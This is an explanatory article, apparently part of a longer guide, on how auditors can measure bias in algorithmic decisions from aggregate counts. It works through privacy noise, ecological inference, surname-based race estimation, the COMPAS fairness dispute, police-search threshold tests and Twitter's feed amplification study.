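In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and several colleagues proved that this protection is general. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence the answers, which also limits how closely the auditor's later questions can fit the particular people in the data. In a simple version of the result, the auditor uses the noisy answers to choose a group to count, such as flagged claimants with a certain profile. On average, the group's share of the data is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its share of the population the data came from.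 Here ε is the total for all the answers that led to the choice, measured for a change to one person's record. At ε = 0.1, a group that makes up 10% of the population would appear as at most 11.1% of the data, on average. At ε = 1 the limit is 27%, which is too loose to offer much reassurance.

Noise strong enough to give this protection also hides real patterns, as it did in the hospital at ε = 0.1. An auditor who wants to explore may do better to have the hospital split its patients at random into two halves, then look for gaps in one half and test the most promising one on the other. No patient is in both halves, so each half can have the full budget. But each half is also a smaller sample, so at ε = 1 the interval around the hospital's gap would grow from ±9.5 to about ±13.7, and a gap of 15 points would only just pass the test.

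## Measuring bias when nobody recorded the group

The calculations so far assume that the organisation can split its counts by group, but many organisations can't. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that American lenders aren't allowed to ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, and that health insurers don't know the race of most of their members. LinkedIn does ask, but it has answers from only about 6% of its American members, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024). An auditor with individual records could try to look people up in another dataset, but this isn't possible with only aggregates, so the auditor needs another way to include group in the calculation.

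### Bounds from separate totals

Suppose a lender approves 60% of its 10,000 applicants, and census figures show that 20% of them belong to group A. Nobody knows which ones. If p is the group's share of applicants and y is the overall approval rate, the group's own approval rate r must satisfy

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{y-(1-p)}{p}\right)\ \le\ r\ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{y}{p}\right).$$

These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound is group A's approval rate if as many approvals as possible went to its members, and the lower bound is its rate if as many as possible went to everybody else. The bounds are useless for this lender because the 6,000 approvals could include all 2,000 members of group A or none, so the group's approval rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

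Totals for separate areas can give a much narrower range for a group's approval rate. In an area where group A makes up 90% of applicants and the lender approves 40% of all applicants, group A's approval rate must lie between 33% and 44%, because the other applicants are too few to change it much. The table splits the lender's applicants into three areas.

| Area | Applicants | In group A | Approved | Approved in group A |
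|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,500 | 1,350 | 600 | 450 to 600 |
| Centre | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 0 to 400 |
| South | 7,500 | 250 | 4,900 | 0 to 250 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 450 to 1,250 |

Group A's approval rate is now between 22.5% and 62.5%, and everyone else's is between 59.4% and 69.4%. Group A's rate could be as much as 47 points lower or 3 points higher, so the auditor can't quite establish a disparity. The bounds would be narrower if the groups lived further apart. Using smaller areas can also narrow them, but privacy noise and suppression degrade their data more.

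### Ecological inference

To get a single figure from these totals, the auditor has to assume something about each group's approval rate within each area. The neighbourhood model assumes that the lender approves both groups at the same rate within an area. Group A's overall approval rate is then 45% and everyone else's is 64%, a gap of 18.5 points that comes entirely from where people live.

Ecological regression, which Leo Goodman introduced in 1953, instead plots each area's approval rate against group A's share of the area and fits a straight line through the points. For this lender, extending the line gives an approval rate of 36% for an imaginary area where everyone belongs to group A and 66% for one where nobody does, a gap of 30 points. The method assumes that each group's approval rate is unrelated to the mix of people in the area. An auditor can't tell from the totals which assumption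 is right.

A wrong assumption can reverse the conclusion. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did best in the North Carolina counties with the most Black residents, but in a survey only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had supported him. His votes came from white people, who were more likely to support him if they lived in counties with many Black residents, according to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026). Concluding from the county results that Black voters supported Wallace would be an ecological fallacy, a false conclusion about individuals drawn from area averages. W. S. Robinson showed in 1950 that the trend across areas can even have the opposite sign to the relationship among individuals, as recounted in *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R ×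 C methods*.

An auditor can easily make the same mistake. If a fraud model flags more people in districts with many migrants, the people flagged may be the migrants or their neighbours.

In 1997, the political scientist Gary King published the best-known attempt to solve this problem. His method uses each area's overall rate to limit the possible pairs of group rates. In the lender's northern area, 0.9 times group A's rate plus 0.1 times everyone else's must equal 0.4, so the possible pairs form a line. King assumes that the true pairs for all areas come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100%. The method estimates that distribution from all the lines together, then uses it to find the most plausible part of each line.

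King's estimates always stay within the bounds, whereas Goodman's can be negative or exceed 100%. But King also assumes that a group's rate is unrelated to the area's mix, because he uses the same distribution for every area. Wallace's results show that this assumption can be false.

Kuriwaki and McCartan tested these and newer methods on voting data where the truth was known, and all tended to overestimate how differently racial groups voted. One reason was that Black voters in heavily Black neighbourhoods had too much influence on the estimates for Black voters in general. Adjusting for the areas' other characteristics can help, but not if those characteristics nearly determine the racial mix, because that leaves too little variation to learn from. In *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025) recommend always testing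 how much the answer changes if the assumption is somewhat wrong.

In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) narrow the range of possible gaps by assuming only the direction of two differences. Suppose the lender approves group A less often than others in the same area, and approves people in either group less often where group A is more common. The true gap must then lie between the results of the neighbourhood model and ecological regression, which are 18.5 and 30 points for this lender. This range is much narrower than the original −3 to 47, and it excludes zero.

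They applied this idea to COVID-19 vaccination in American counties and found that between 61% and 81% of Democrats had been vaccinated, compared with 33% to 56% of Republicans. The assumption made the range for the gap about 67% narrower. To support the assumption, they checked the directions in about a million individual health records. An auditor could do the same with a much smaller labelled sample, since even an unrepresentative one may show the directions correctly.

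### Estimating race from names and addresses

An organisation that holds names and addresses can use them to estimate each person's race. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Kallus and colleagues note that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

BISG combines two census tables, one showing the racial make-up of each common surname and the other showing where each racial group lives. For race r, surname s and location g,

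$$\Pr(r\mid s,g)=\frac{\Pr(r\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}\Pr(r'\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r')}.$$

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. An applicant with this surname lives in a neighbourhood with 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for white, so the applicant has a 0.6 / 2.2 = 27% chance of being Black. Location can outweigh even a distinctive surname. In a mock table from Badrinarayanan and colleagues, someone called Washington in a Puerto Rican postcode has a 90.5% chance of being Hispanic and an 8.4% chance of being Black.

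The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. This isn't quite true. People called Kim, for example, are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. The method also needs census tables that few other countries publish. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the surname table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. This version was about as accurate as BISG on American voter files and also worked for religious sects in Lebanon, but it can't identify who is disabled, because names don't indicate disability.

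### How wrong labels change a gap

Say the lender approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other. If 80% of the people in each inferred group have the right label, and the errors are unrelated to the decisions, the measured rates are

$$0.8\times 60\%+0.2\times 50\%=58\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\times 50\%+0.2\times 60\%=52\%.$$

The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-e_1-e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the shares of wrong labels in the two inferred groups. If these shares add up to 0.4, a 10-point gap appears as 6 points, and an auditor who knows the shares can divide 6 by 0.6 to recover the 10 points. Dividing also increases the margin of error by two-thirds, so the audit needs nearly three times as many people to be as precise as one with correct labels.

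A method's overall accuracy is a poor guide to these shares. BISG mislabels only 15.1% of Florida voters, according to a figure cited in *STRATA* (2025), but when it labels someone as a member of a small minority, that label can be wrong far more often.

Errors correlated with the decisions can make a gap look larger instead. *STRATA* also notes that BISG often classifies minority residents of affluent areas as white. Suppose half of group A live in affluent areas, where the lender approves 70% of them, and half in poorer areas, where it approves 50%. The lender approves 70% of everyone else, so the true gap is 10 points. If the method recognises only the members in poorer areas, the measured gap doubles to 20 points, and dividing by 0.6 would increase the error. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) set out to explain why methods that give each person a single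 label had exaggerated disparities in practice, and showed that such methods can either overstate or understate them.

Using the probabilities themselves avoids some of these errors. The applicant with a 27% chance of being Black then counts as 0.27 of a Black applicant and 0.73 of a white one. The lender can add up these fractions separately for approved and rejected applicants and release only the sums, so the auditor never sees individual records. Because each applicant's fractions add up to 1, the table of sums needs no more privacy noise than an ordinary table of counts. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned each Florida voter their most likely race, they overestimated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 points. Adding up the probabilities instead reduced the error to 1.4 points.

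Getting the size of each group right doesn't guarantee the right gap, however. In McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, the test was the difference between Black and white voters in North Carolina who register as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 points, but the most popular BISG estimate was 24.1. Weighting by probabilities assumes that race makes no further difference among people with the same surname and location. A Black Smith and a white Smith on the same street would be equally likely to register as Democrats. (The neighbourhood model is the same calculation with location alone.)

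McCartan and colleagues propose BIRDiE, which assumes instead that surnames make no difference to outcomes among people of the same race in the same place. Its estimate of 48.5 points removed about 80% of the error. The assumption about surnames is reasonable for a credit score that doesn't use names, but not for a recruiter who may reject applicants because of their names. BIRDiE also needs outcomes broken down by surname and location, so in an aggregate-only audit it would have to run on the organisation's own servers.

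### Correcting audits of ad delivery

An auditor of an advertising platform usually can't use the probabilities, because the platform reports only how many people saw an ad. Instead, the auditor builds an audience of people labelled Black or white and runs two ads to it at the same time, so that a difference in who sees them suggests an effect of the platform's algorithm.

In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) prove that if the algorithm responds to people's true race, wrong race labels in such an audit always make its skew look smaller and never create a skew where none exists. They then applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on file, with a 50% probability threshold for assigning a label. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white, and 14% of those labelled white were Black.

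Their correction uses these error rates to work backwards from the platform's totals. In a simplified version with only two groups, take an audience of 5,000 people labelled Black and 5,000 labelled white. The platform reports that 321 of the first 5,000 and 372 of the second saw a job ad. If b and w are the unknown shares of Black and white people who saw it, then

$$0.53\,b+0.47\,w=\frac{321}{5000},\qquad 0.14\,b+0.86\,w=\frac{372}{5000}.$$

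Solving these equations gives b ≈ 5.2% and w ≈ 7.8%. With correct labels, the Black share of the people who saw the ad would have been 40%, 10 percentage points lower than for a neutral ad. With the wrong labels, the share is 46.3%, so the skew appears to be only 3.7 points.

In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the uncorrected totals missed skews in which the ad reached Black users at about 74% to 92% of the neutral rate. Correct labels would have revealed these skews, and the corrected totals did reveal them. Larger audiences and a stricter threshold for labels both reduced the problem. At a threshold of 70%, for example, the share of white people among those labelled Black fell to 38%.

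The improvement in detection is less impressive than it looks, because the correction magnifies random error along with the skew, while the significance test treats the corrected totals as if they were counts of the true groups. In the example above, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so roughly 20% of the time. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their correction accounts for only the expected error, not its variance.

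The auditor should therefore use the uncorrected totals to decide whether there is a skew, and the corrected ones to estimate its size. The auditor would need an audience about seven times as large to detect this skew as reliably as with correct labels. The proof also depends on the algorithm responding to race itself. If the algorithm responds to neighbourhood, which BISG also uses, the labelling errors are related to delivery and the correction can give a wrong estimate.

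### What stays unidentified

More data can't remove the need for assumptions like these. Kallus and colleagues consider an auditor who has one dataset with decisions, names and addresses, and another with race, names and addresses, but can't match individuals across the two. They prove that even unlimited data of this kind can't determine the racial gap in decisions unless names and addresses perfectly predict either race or the decision for almost everyone.

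As with the lender's three areas, the auditor knows what share of people with a given surname and address belongs to group A and what share the lender approved, but not how the two overlap. The Fréchet bounds apply to each combination of surname and address, and adding up the bounds gives the narrowest range the auditor can justify from the data alone. The same approach gives a range for differences in true and false positive rates.

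That range can be wide. In a test on 14,903 American mortgage applications that used county and income in place of names, every range contained the true gap in approval rates but also included zero. Using income as well as county barely helped.

The results were better for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Genetic variants that affect the right dose are also strongly related to race. Kallus and colleagues used these variants to establish that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients than others. They still couldn't tell whether it served Black or white patients better.

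They conclude that any single estimate of a gap is in some sense spurious. That seems too strong a claim about methods like BIRDiE, which came within about 6 points of a 54.6-point gap. But such an estimate depends on an assumption the auditor usually can't test, so the bounds are worth publishing beside it.

### Joining labels that someone else holds

Auditors can avoid estimating group labels if another body already has them. In the DUO audit, Statistics Netherlands had data on the students' origins and could count students by origin in each risk category. That works if both sides trust one office with the combined data. Secure computation can produce the same counts without anyone seeing the combined data.

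xD's *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025) describes a demonstration by a team at the US Census Bureau. In its scenario, the bureau knows people's demographic groups, and another government agency has a model but no demographic data. They use Private Join and Compute, an open-source protocol from Google, which works roughly as follows.

1. The bureau lists the ID numbers of people in one group. The agency lists the IDs of everyone on whom it tested the model, with a 1 if the prediction was right and a 0 if it was wrong.

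2. Each side scrambles its IDs with a secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of the keys doesn't matter, so the same ID produces the same code on both lists. Both sides also shuffle their lists, so neither can trace a code back to a person on the other's list.

3. The agency encrypts its 1s and 0s in a form that allows addition without decryption. The bureau adds up the values for the matching codes and returns the encrypted total, which only the agency can decrypt.

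4. Both sides learn N, the number of people on both lists. The agency also learns K, the number of correct predictions among them, and K/N is the model's accuracy for that group.

They then repeat the procedure for each group.

Accuracy alone can hide a serious problem. In the hospital example, the software was right about 88% of group A and 86% of group B, but it caught 70% of the deteriorating patients in one group and only 55% in the other. The hospital could find this gap by running the same protocol with different columns of 1s and 0s. For each group, it would run the protocol once with a 1 for every patient who deteriorated, once with a 1 for every patient who was flagged, and once with a 1 for every patient who both deteriorated and was flagged. Together with N, the three sums give the whole confusion matrix.

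The protocol hides the lists, but its results can still reveal a patient's group. If the hospital submitted a list of one patient, N would show whether that patient belonged to the group. A minimum list size would prevent this but not a differencing attack with two long lists, so the results need noise as well. The IDs must also match. If they depend on addresses or the spelling of names, and these vary more often in one group, more of that group's members will drop out of the count.

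xD used public data, so its demonstration shows that the calculation works but not that agencies would agree to it. The team hopes that the Census Bureau could one day offer "Demographic Disparities as a Service" to trusted partners.

LinkedIn uses a related method to combine race estimates with data on how its systems treat members. Both parties to the computation are inside LinkedIn, so the encryption protects members' data from the company's own staff but gives outsiders no access.

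### Objections from the people in the data

Some people object to the label itself, however well the organisation protects it. Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics* describes the harm of assigning people to the wrong group, or to categories that don't fit them, as when a form has no option for someone who is neither male nor female. It recommends that organisations that infer labels also let people state their own or check the inferred ones.

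Badrinarayanan and colleagues reply that LinkedIn assigns nobody a race. It calculates probabilities only while a test is running, never stores them and lets members opt out. This answers the fear of a permanent file well, but it is less convincing to someone who doesn't want LinkedIn to guess their race at all, since members have to know about the practice to opt out. A guess is arguably the right measure for some audits. Airbnb studies whether hosts reject guests because of the race they perceive from names and photos, and a host may discriminate based on a mistaken impression.

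Others fear what a government or an attacker could do with the data, for instance in places where gay sex is a crime. Partnership on AI recommends adding noise to each person's answer on their own device, so the true answer never leaves it, and limiting how long organisations can use the data. Apple, for example, asks people who keep an ID in its Wallet app whether it may use their data to check for bias, and uses the data for only 90 days.

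Adding noise on each device can hide a small group, though. Suppose 20 of 500 users belong to a religious minority, and each user's phone randomises a yes-or-no answer about membership at ε = 1. The estimate of the group's size will typically be off by about 21 people, more than the group's actual size. Adding noise once, to the total, would reduce the typical error to about 1.4 people, but users would have to trust the organisation with their true answers.

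Consent creates a similar problem, because people with the most to fear are often the least willing to answer. Researchers found that a question about citizenship on the US census made people skip more questions and report fewer Hispanic household members. An audit that relies on volunteers may therefore miss many of the people it is meant to protect. Partnership on AI suggests involving the affected communities in these decisions, and notes that a small group may prefer a larger ε if that lets auditors detect bias against its members.

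## Why a correct table can mislead

An auditor with exact counts and correct group labels can still reach a false conclusion. In this hypothetical example, an employer's software selects applicants for interview, and the auditor receives these figures.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for job X | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Selected for job Y | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
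| Selected overall | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

The software selects both groups at the same rate within each job, yet group A's overall selection rate is more than twice group B's. The 24-point gap comes entirely from where people applied. Group A sent 80% of its applications to job X, while group B sent 20%. Job X's selection rate is 40 points higher than job Y's, so the 60-point difference in application shares produces a gap of 0.6 × 40 = 24 points.

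In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that appears in a total disappears or reverses in each of its parts. A small change to this example would produce a reversal. If the software selected 55% of group B's applicants for job X and 12% of those for job Y, group B would have a higher selection rate than group A for both jobs, but its overall rate would still be only 20.6%.

An overall selection rate can also hide a bias. Suppose 200 members of group A apply for job X and 800 for job Y, and the software selects 60% of the applicants for X and 15% of those for Y. In group B, 400 apply for job X and 600 for job Y, and the software selects 45% and 10%. Both groups then have an overall rate of 24%, although the software favours group A for each job.

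An auditor can check for this by requesting the numbers of applicants and selections by group and by job. In other audits, the counts should be split by whatever unit makes the decision, such as a bank's branches or the versions of a model. An auditor who needs a single figure per group can apply each group's rates to the same mix of jobs. If each group sent half its applications to each job, both groups in the table would have a selection rate of 30%. In the example with the hidden bias, the rates would be 37.5% for group A and 27.5% for group B.

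### When controlling for a variable hides discrimination

Even if the split by job clears the software, the employer may still have discriminated. If a recruiter steered group B towards job Y, or if adverts for job X reached mostly group A, the choice of job is part of the discrimination, and comparing people within each job leaves that part out of the result. The auditor should therefore also keep the overall figure and find out who decided which job each person applied for. If the organisation influenced that decision, the auditor should also request counts for it.

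*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two errors an auditor can make. Leaving out a relevant factor, such as the job, causes omitted-variable bias, and controlling for an irrelevant one causes included-variable bias.

Suppose an employer gives applicants a quiz, which 700 of 1,000 people in group A pass and 400 of 1,000 in group B. The employer hires half of those who pass in each group and nobody who fails, so it hires 35% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap disappears when the auditor splits the table by quiz result. But if the quiz has nothing to do with how well people do the job, it causes an unfair gap, and controlling for it hides the problem.

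Jung and colleagues propose a method called risk-adjusted regression. The auditor first uses all the available information to estimate the one thing the decision-maker may legitimately care about, such as how well an applicant would perform. The auditor then compares decisions across groups for people with similar estimates, controlling for nothing else, and calculates how much the result would change if some unrecorded factor also mattered. In the quiz example, the quiz would not affect the estimate because it doesn't predict performance, so the gap would reappear. Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and found that the traditional tests can mislead.

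The last two steps of an aggregate-only audit require only a table of decisions by group and band of estimated risk, but someone has to fit the risk model to individual records first. The audited system's own score can't be used as the risk estimate. If the system selects everyone who scores above 70, people with the same score get the same decision whatever their group, so the table would show no gap between groups however biased the score was.

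### The COMPAS dispute

Two parties can also accept every number in a table and still disagree about the conclusion. In 2016 ProPublica published a comparison of defendants' COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended within two years. The counts below group medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
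| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Reoffended, among higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Reoffended, among everyone | 51.4% | 39.4% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, both read the same eight counts correctly but compared different rates. ProPublica pointed to the false positive rates, which showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that the label meant about the same for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants who had it went on to reoffend.

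Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that measures like these must conflict when one group reoffends more often than the other. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, TPR its true positive rate, and PPV the share of people labelled higher risk who do reoffend. The false positive rate is then

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\text{TPR}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}.$$

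The false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV, where p is the share of people who reoffend, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders labeled higher-risk, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labeled higher-risk who reoffend. The first factor is the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender. Multiplying it by TPR gives the number of correct higher-risk labels per non-reoffender, and the last factor is the number of wrong labels per correct one. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but a different p, their false positive rates have to differ.

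An auditor can use this formula to check how far false positive rates would differ if the tool had the same PPV and true positive rate for both groups. If COMPAS had achieved a PPV of 61% and a true positive rate of 65% for both, its false positive rates would still have been 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, a gap of 17 points. The actual gap was 21 points.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked for a calibrated score that also gives the same average to reoffenders in both groups, and the same average to non-reoffenders in both groups. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated system the scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend, so the group's average score is p:

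$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad \frac{x}{1-y}=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be too, unless the predictor is perfect and gives every reoffender a 1 and everyone else a 0.

More data can't resolve this kind of conflict, so the auditor has to decide whose question to answer. A judge needs Northpointe's figure to interpret a label. ProPublica's figure measures the chance that a defendant who won't reoffend is labeled high-risk, and it seems the better choice when a wrong label could keep someone in jail. Publishing the counts lets others calculate the measure they prefer.

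Both theorems take the recorded outcomes as given, but the outcomes recorded in the Florida data are arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true difference in reoffending is smaller than 12 points, and the label doesn't mean the same thing for both groups. The auditor would need another source of data on offending to check this.

### Why equal hit rates can hide unequal thresholds

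Outcomes are even harder to interpret when the organisation learns them only for the people it selects. The police find out whether a driver was carrying drugs or weapons only if they search the car. The economist Gary Becker proposed judging such decisions by their success rate. If searches of Black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, an auditor using this outcome test would conclude that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

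The test can fail because a hit rate is an average over everyone officers search, whereas discrimination depends on the threshold, the lowest level of suspicion at which they search someone. Suppose officers search white drivers who are more than 50% likely to have contraband, and Black drivers who are more than 30% likely. Most drivers of both races have a 1% chance. Of the other white drivers, some have a 40% chance and some 60%, and officers search only those at 60%. The other Black drivers are split equally between 40% and 80%, and officers search them all. The hit rate is 60% for both races, even though officers search Black drivers with a 40% chance and not white drivers with the same chance.

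The outcome test can also indicate discrimination where there is none. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone whose chance is above 10% will have hit rates of 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, even though they apply the same threshold to both. "Infra-marginality" refers to the people well above the threshold, who determine the hit rate.

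Adding the search rate doesn't fully solve the problem. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. In one, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue, so officers discriminate against red drivers. In the other, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue, so they discriminate against blue drivers. An auditor who had only the search and hit rates couldn't tell the two situations apart.

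### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues therefore estimate the thresholds themselves, using data from many police departments at once. They assume that an officer who stops a driver judges the chance that the driver has contraband, and searches if that chance exceeds the department's threshold for the driver's race. They also assume that the chances among stopped drivers follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with one parameter for its average and another for its spread. The search rate is the area under the curve to the right of the threshold, and the hit rate is the average chance among the drivers searched.

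Each race in each department has three unknowns (the average, the spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates. With four races and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. The model reduces the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the curve's average and spread each combine a race effect, which is the same in every department, with a department effect, which is the same for every race. It also pulls estimates for departments with few stops towards the state average.

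The test needs only the numbers of stops, searches and hits for each race in each department. For North Carolina, 1,200 counts could therefore replace the records of 4.5 million stops. These are the results for the state's 100 largest local departments:

| Drivers | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
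| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

Black and white drivers had similar hit rates, but the estimated search threshold was only about half as high for Black drivers. The threshold is how likely contraband must seem before officers search. In Raleigh, officers found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which suggests bias against white drivers under the outcome test. But the estimated thresholds were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, so if the model is right, the test pointed the wrong way. One likely explanation is that officers more often saw suspected contraband before searching Black drivers. Such searches succeed 52% of the time, which raises the hit rate for Black drivers.

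The estimates are reliable only if officers accurately judge the chance of finding contraband and any legitimate reason for a lower threshold is unrelated to race. The second condition may not hold, for example because officers can search people on probation on weaker evidence. When Simoiu and colleagues counted only searches that required stronger evidence, the gap remained, with thresholds of 40% for white drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. They also replaced race with the day of the week, and the test correctly found almost no difference. But they couldn't check whether officers suspected more serious crimes when they searched Black drivers, because the data doesn't record the suspected offence. The test also takes the stops as given, so it can't detect bias in whom officers pull over.

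*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) offers an alternative that an auditor can apply by eye. The test reports discrimination only when officers search one group more often and have a lower hit rate for that group, meaning that a smaller share of those searches find contraband. In simulations, a finding of discrimination was nearly always correct. However, the test is often inconclusive, especially when the groups differ greatly in the share of people who carry contraband. In North Carolina, it was inconclusive for Black and white drivers in 42 of the 100 departments, including Raleigh, because the group searched more often also had the higher hit rate.

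The guarantee behind this simpler test also holds only if one group's share of drivers rises or falls steadily as risk increases. The red and blue drivers don't meet this condition, because the blue group has more people at both extremes of risk. Simoiu and colleagues consider such a case quite ordinary, whereas the 2024 simulations suggest that departures from the condition are usually too small to matter. An auditor with data from many departments or branches can run both tests, and should be cautious if the results disagree.

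When software applies one cut-off to everyone, the auditor can ask for the cut-off and check whether the score is calibrated. Those checks aren't enough when staff make the final choice, as they did at DUO. Even if home visits had uncovered misuse equally often in every group of students, staff could still have required more suspicion for some groups than for others.

### Twitter's control group

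Auditors using the threshold test infer what officers did from a model of how officers think. Auditors can rely on fewer assumptions if the organisation has run a randomised experiment. When Twitter (now X) introduced a personalised home feed in 2016, it withheld the new feed from a random 1% of users, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Because Twitter chose this control group at random, a difference between its members and other users is evidence of what personalisation did.

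Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared the control group with a random 4% of users who had the personalised feed. They counted how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given politician or party on a given day. Since the second group was four times as large, they calculated

$$\text{amplification}=\frac{\text{people reached with the personalised feed}+1}{4\times(\text{people reached in the control group}+1)}-1.$$

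If the group with the personalised feed were four times the size of the control group, and a party's tweets reached 8,000 people in the first and 1,000 in the second, the party's amplification would be about 100%, meaning the personalised feed doubled its reach after adjusting for group size. Adding one to each count prevents division by zero. An outside auditor could repeat the calculation with only two counts per party per day.

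The study covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, the feed amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. There was no significant difference in Germany. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

But when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and personalisation doubles every politician's reach from 1,000 people to 2,000 (after adjusting for the size of the groups). In the control group, no two politicians share any readers, so each party reaches 2,000 people. With personalisation, the first party's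 politicians still share no readers and together reach 4,000 people, an amplification of 100%. The second party's politicians now have 1,000 readers in common and together reach only 3,000, an amplification of 50%. An auditor should therefore ask for amplification by party and by individual politician.

The results also depended on the choice of labels. To study news, the researchers used two sets of ratings of American outlets' political bias, from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. AllSides rates news from *The New York Times* as leaning left, while Ad Fontes rates it as neutral. By the AllSides ratings, the feed amplified partisan outlets on both sides more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. By the Ad Fontes ratings, it amplified partisan left outlets noticeably less than the others.

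The experiment couldn't show why the right gained more. The ranking models predicted which tweets a user would like, share or answer, so right-wing parties might have gained more because their tweets drew more reactions, or because of some other feature of the system. Imana and colleagues cite this limitation as a reason to query a platform's relevance scores instead of counting impressions.

Even the comparison between the two groups was imperfect. People in the control group saw tweets that others had shared from personalised feeds, which probably made the groups more alike and the measured effect too small. They also received personalised recommendations elsewhere on Twitter, such as in search and trends. Twitter had also used the experiment to improve the feed, so the system changed over the years. The figures describe Twitter in 2020 and are weak evidence about X today, but the method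 would work on any platform that keeps such a control group.

### Paired advertising tests

An auditor without access to a company's experiments can run their own as a customer. Advertising platforms tell advertisers how many people saw an ad, often by age, gender or location. An auditor can learn little about the algorithm from one such report, because the audience also depends on the ad's budget, rival bids and who was online. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues ran identical Facebook ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience ranged from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest.

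Researchers have separated the algorithm's effect from other influences by running different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and comparing the reports. Rival bids and the mix of people online affect all the ads equally. If two ads both reach audiences that are 60% male, there is no sign that the algorithm treats them differently. If one reaches an audience that is 60% male and the other 40%, the difference must come from how the platform handles their content.

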